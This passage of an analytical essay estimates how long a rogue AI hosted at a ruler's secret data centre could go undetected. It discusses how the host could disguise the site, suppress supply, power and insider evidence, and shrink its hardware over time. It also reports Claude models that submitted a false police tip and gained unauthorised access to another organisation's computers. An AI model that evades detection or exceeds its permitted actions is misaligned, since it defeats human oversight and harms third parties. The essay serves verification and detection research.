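This example uses invented numbers to show how several kinds of evidence combine. Suppose a ruler is sheltering a 10-megawatt site. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that satellite images or power records expose it, a 5 per cent chance that an insider does, and a 15 per cent chance that chip sales records do. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that if one fails to expose the site, the others are no more likely to fail.

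The chance that the site stays secret for a year is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.73, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of exposure that year. Under the formula for repeated years, the chance of exposure within three years is about 62 per cent. The median delay before exposure is a little over two years.

Halving all three chances roughly doubles the median time to exposure. But the host might also defeat all three kinds of evidence at once, because the same ruler may control the customs office, the electricity company and the engineers' visas. He can't stop a satellite from photographing the building, but he can call it a national computing centre. The last row of this table assumes a 40 per cent chance that he succeeds completely, and uses the original chances if he doesn't.

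| Assumption | Exposed within one year | Within three years | Within ten years | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 10, 5 and 15 per cent | 27% | 62% | 96% | 2.2 years |
| All three chances halved | 14% | 37% | 79% | 4.5 years |
| 40 per cent chance that the host suppresses everything | 16% | 37% | 58% | 5.6 years |

The last two rows match at three years and then diverge. The deal is eventually exposed if each kind of evidence is merely weak, but not if the host can suppress all of it. After three years without exposure, the chance that the host can do so has risen from 40 to 63 per cent, so the chance of exposure in the fourth year is only 10 per cent.

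The 27 per cent also covers only discovery of the site. If only an insider could reveal what the ruler received, the chance of learning that within three years is 14 per cent, and the median delay is more than 13 years.

### Reasons to expect faster exposure

The chips have to come from abroad, and few companies make them, which helps investigators. They have already found shipments of about the size a hosting site would need. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips, somewhat fewer than a 10-megawatt site could run.

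But weapons also have to come from abroad, and Mobutu's certificates got them to UNITA for years. The five American prosecutions in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* similarly involve legitimate-looking companies and falsely labelled goods. According to the same article, the US Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips shipped to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Licences leave a record of who asked for the chips and why. But they also make a government's assurances about the buyer more valuable, and a ruler could sell those assurances as Mobutu sold his for weapons.

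An AI's power demand is a weaker reason to expect early exposure than it seems. Thailand supplied electricity to the fraud compounds across its border for years before it cut them off. An electricity company that notices a steady 10-megawatt load may have no reason to ask what it is for, because the user is a paying customer.

Foreign governments would be far more interested in a runaway AI than they were in Savimbi's diamonds, so they would probably search harder and find the site sooner than the historical cases suggest. But they might not share what they found, a problem Fowler met when he sought intelligence on UNITA. A government that had found an AI site might prefer to watch it or to press the ruler privately. Public exposure could then still take a long time, even though the people best placed to act already knew.

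Chip makers can inspect their customers' sites and stop supplying them, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. The arms agency Armscor similarly refused to sell to Zaire on suspicion alone. Refusing to sell limits what a suspected customer can buy next but does not recover chips already delivered.

AI tools should make it much faster to search records. They could help where evidence is already in an official archive but nobody has read it, though they can't shorten the wait for a leak. A program that read every bank's reports to the American government might have flagged the millions of dollars in cash that Riggs's supposed timber exporter was depositing. The same technology can also produce many false leads for investigators. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical intelligence cheap while spreading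 a flood of disinformation and noise.

### Reasons to expect slower exposure

Violence drew attention to Wagner and to the fraud compounds, but a quiet computing site might involve none. If the AI operation broke into computers or stole money, most of its victims would be abroad. The people the fraud compounds robbed often knew only a false name on a screen, and their complaints did not lead quickly to a particular building.

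An AI operation that paid for everything in advance would have no creditors to demand its true accounts, as Mozambique's creditors did. Paying in advance is plausible for rented servers, but less so for a larger site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips in 2025 at about $500,000. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost more than $300 million, excluding the building. An outside actor might need a lender for that, and a lender can go bankrupt, as two of Bhutan's did.

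The biggest obstacle to exposing an AI hosting deal is probably that the site would look like an ordinary data centre. A real field hospital gave the Emirates an innocent explanation for their flights to Amdjarass. A computing centre could get similar cover by serving a university by day while renting most of its machines to someone else. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that known data centres contain no hidden rooms where extra chips could run, but inspectors could do that only if the host let them in.

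### Fewer people who could talk

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes people as the most likely source of leaks in any secure project. Secret projects used to need many of them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 at its peak, according to the same paper. A 10-megawatt site might need a few dozen technicians and guards, and rented servers might need nobody in the country except the official who was paid. An AI system could do much of the bookkeeping and correspondence once handled by people like Jóhannes Stefánsson, the manager who exposed Samherji's dealings in Namibia.

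*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says that a secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the more important it is. If each insider had a 1 per cent chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one would talk that year would be 39 per cent with 50 insiders and 5 per cent with five.

Real insiders may be even more discreet than that. The number of people who know a secret matters less when none of them has a reason to reveal it. Dozens of people partly knew about the Simandou bribery, yet it stayed secret for about as long as Savimbi's bargain with Eyadema, which very few people knew about.

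Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements nevertheless put a lot of weight on human sources. Scher and Thiergart count spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews as human sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also suggests research into lie detection, for use on high-risk researchers and on officials who probably know about such projects. The reasoning is that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes were, because only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

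The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen of them use roughly 16 kilowatts, which no satellite could detect, so the treaty would depend on supply records, compulsory declarations, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

These proposals mostly assume that governments want the information and will protect those who provide it. An engineer in a weak state may have no safe way to report the deal if the president himself is the host. Foreign staff are more likely to come forward, since they can go home first, as Stefánsson did. But even a technician who spoke out might be able to count the chips and describe the guards without knowing who owned the company that paid him, and he would be very unlikely to have seen evidence of the president's share.

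### A false tip in Philadelphia

No one has measured how long a hidden AI operation takes to be exposed, but the delay is known for a much smaller event. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely writing that it might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

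Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police described the delay as two months and called it "unacceptable", though nearly twelve weeks had passed by the time they were told. They had already received the tip, but their system had marked it as spam and never passed it to detectives, and they found it in their records only after the company told them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

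The public learned of it on 9 October from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour and concludes that they had minimal impact on the world. The delay may have been partly because nobody was urgently searching for a stray form.

A more serious incident took longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three, all of which it published in July. In August, about seven months after the January incident, the company found it in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million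 transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case as severe. AI can read far more records than any team of people could, but the first search failed because it didn't include the relevant transcripts.

A developer can search its own systems much more easily than outsiders can search a protected site abroad. Anthropic had transcripts of what its models had done, could search them without anyone's permission and had no opponent destroying evidence. Outsiders looking for a hosted AI would start without the records, and both the ruler and the operation would be working against them. Governments might look harder for a dangerous AI than a company looked for a false tip, but they would first need a reason to suspect it was there. The delay of two to seven months therefore reflects good conditions for discovery and is a poor forecast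 for an AI hosting arrangement.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

Even seven months is a long time in AI. By September, when Anthropic published its account of the January incident, Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. If an investigator took two years to identify a site's user, the operation could have replaced its AI system several times by then.

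In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research ran from 2028 to 2033. In the worked illustration, if a site opened at the end of 2026, outsiders would have an even chance of finding it by early 2029, or by the middle of 2031 if the assumed chances of detection were halved. If evidence of the payment took seven years to emerge, as it did in Guinea and Namibia, it would appear at the end of 2033. On those forecasts, the most important changes in AI could easily come before the deal was exposed.

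The site would also become harder to find over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that dangerous abilities require, and better hardware to fit the same computing into smaller sites. If computing per watt keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, the work of a 10-megawatt site would fit into 1 megawatt after about five years, provided the operators could get new chips. Old satellite images would still show the original building, as they did in Bhutan, but not where the operation had gone. Satellite searches are therefore most likely to succeed in the first few years, when outsiders have had the least time to become suspicious.
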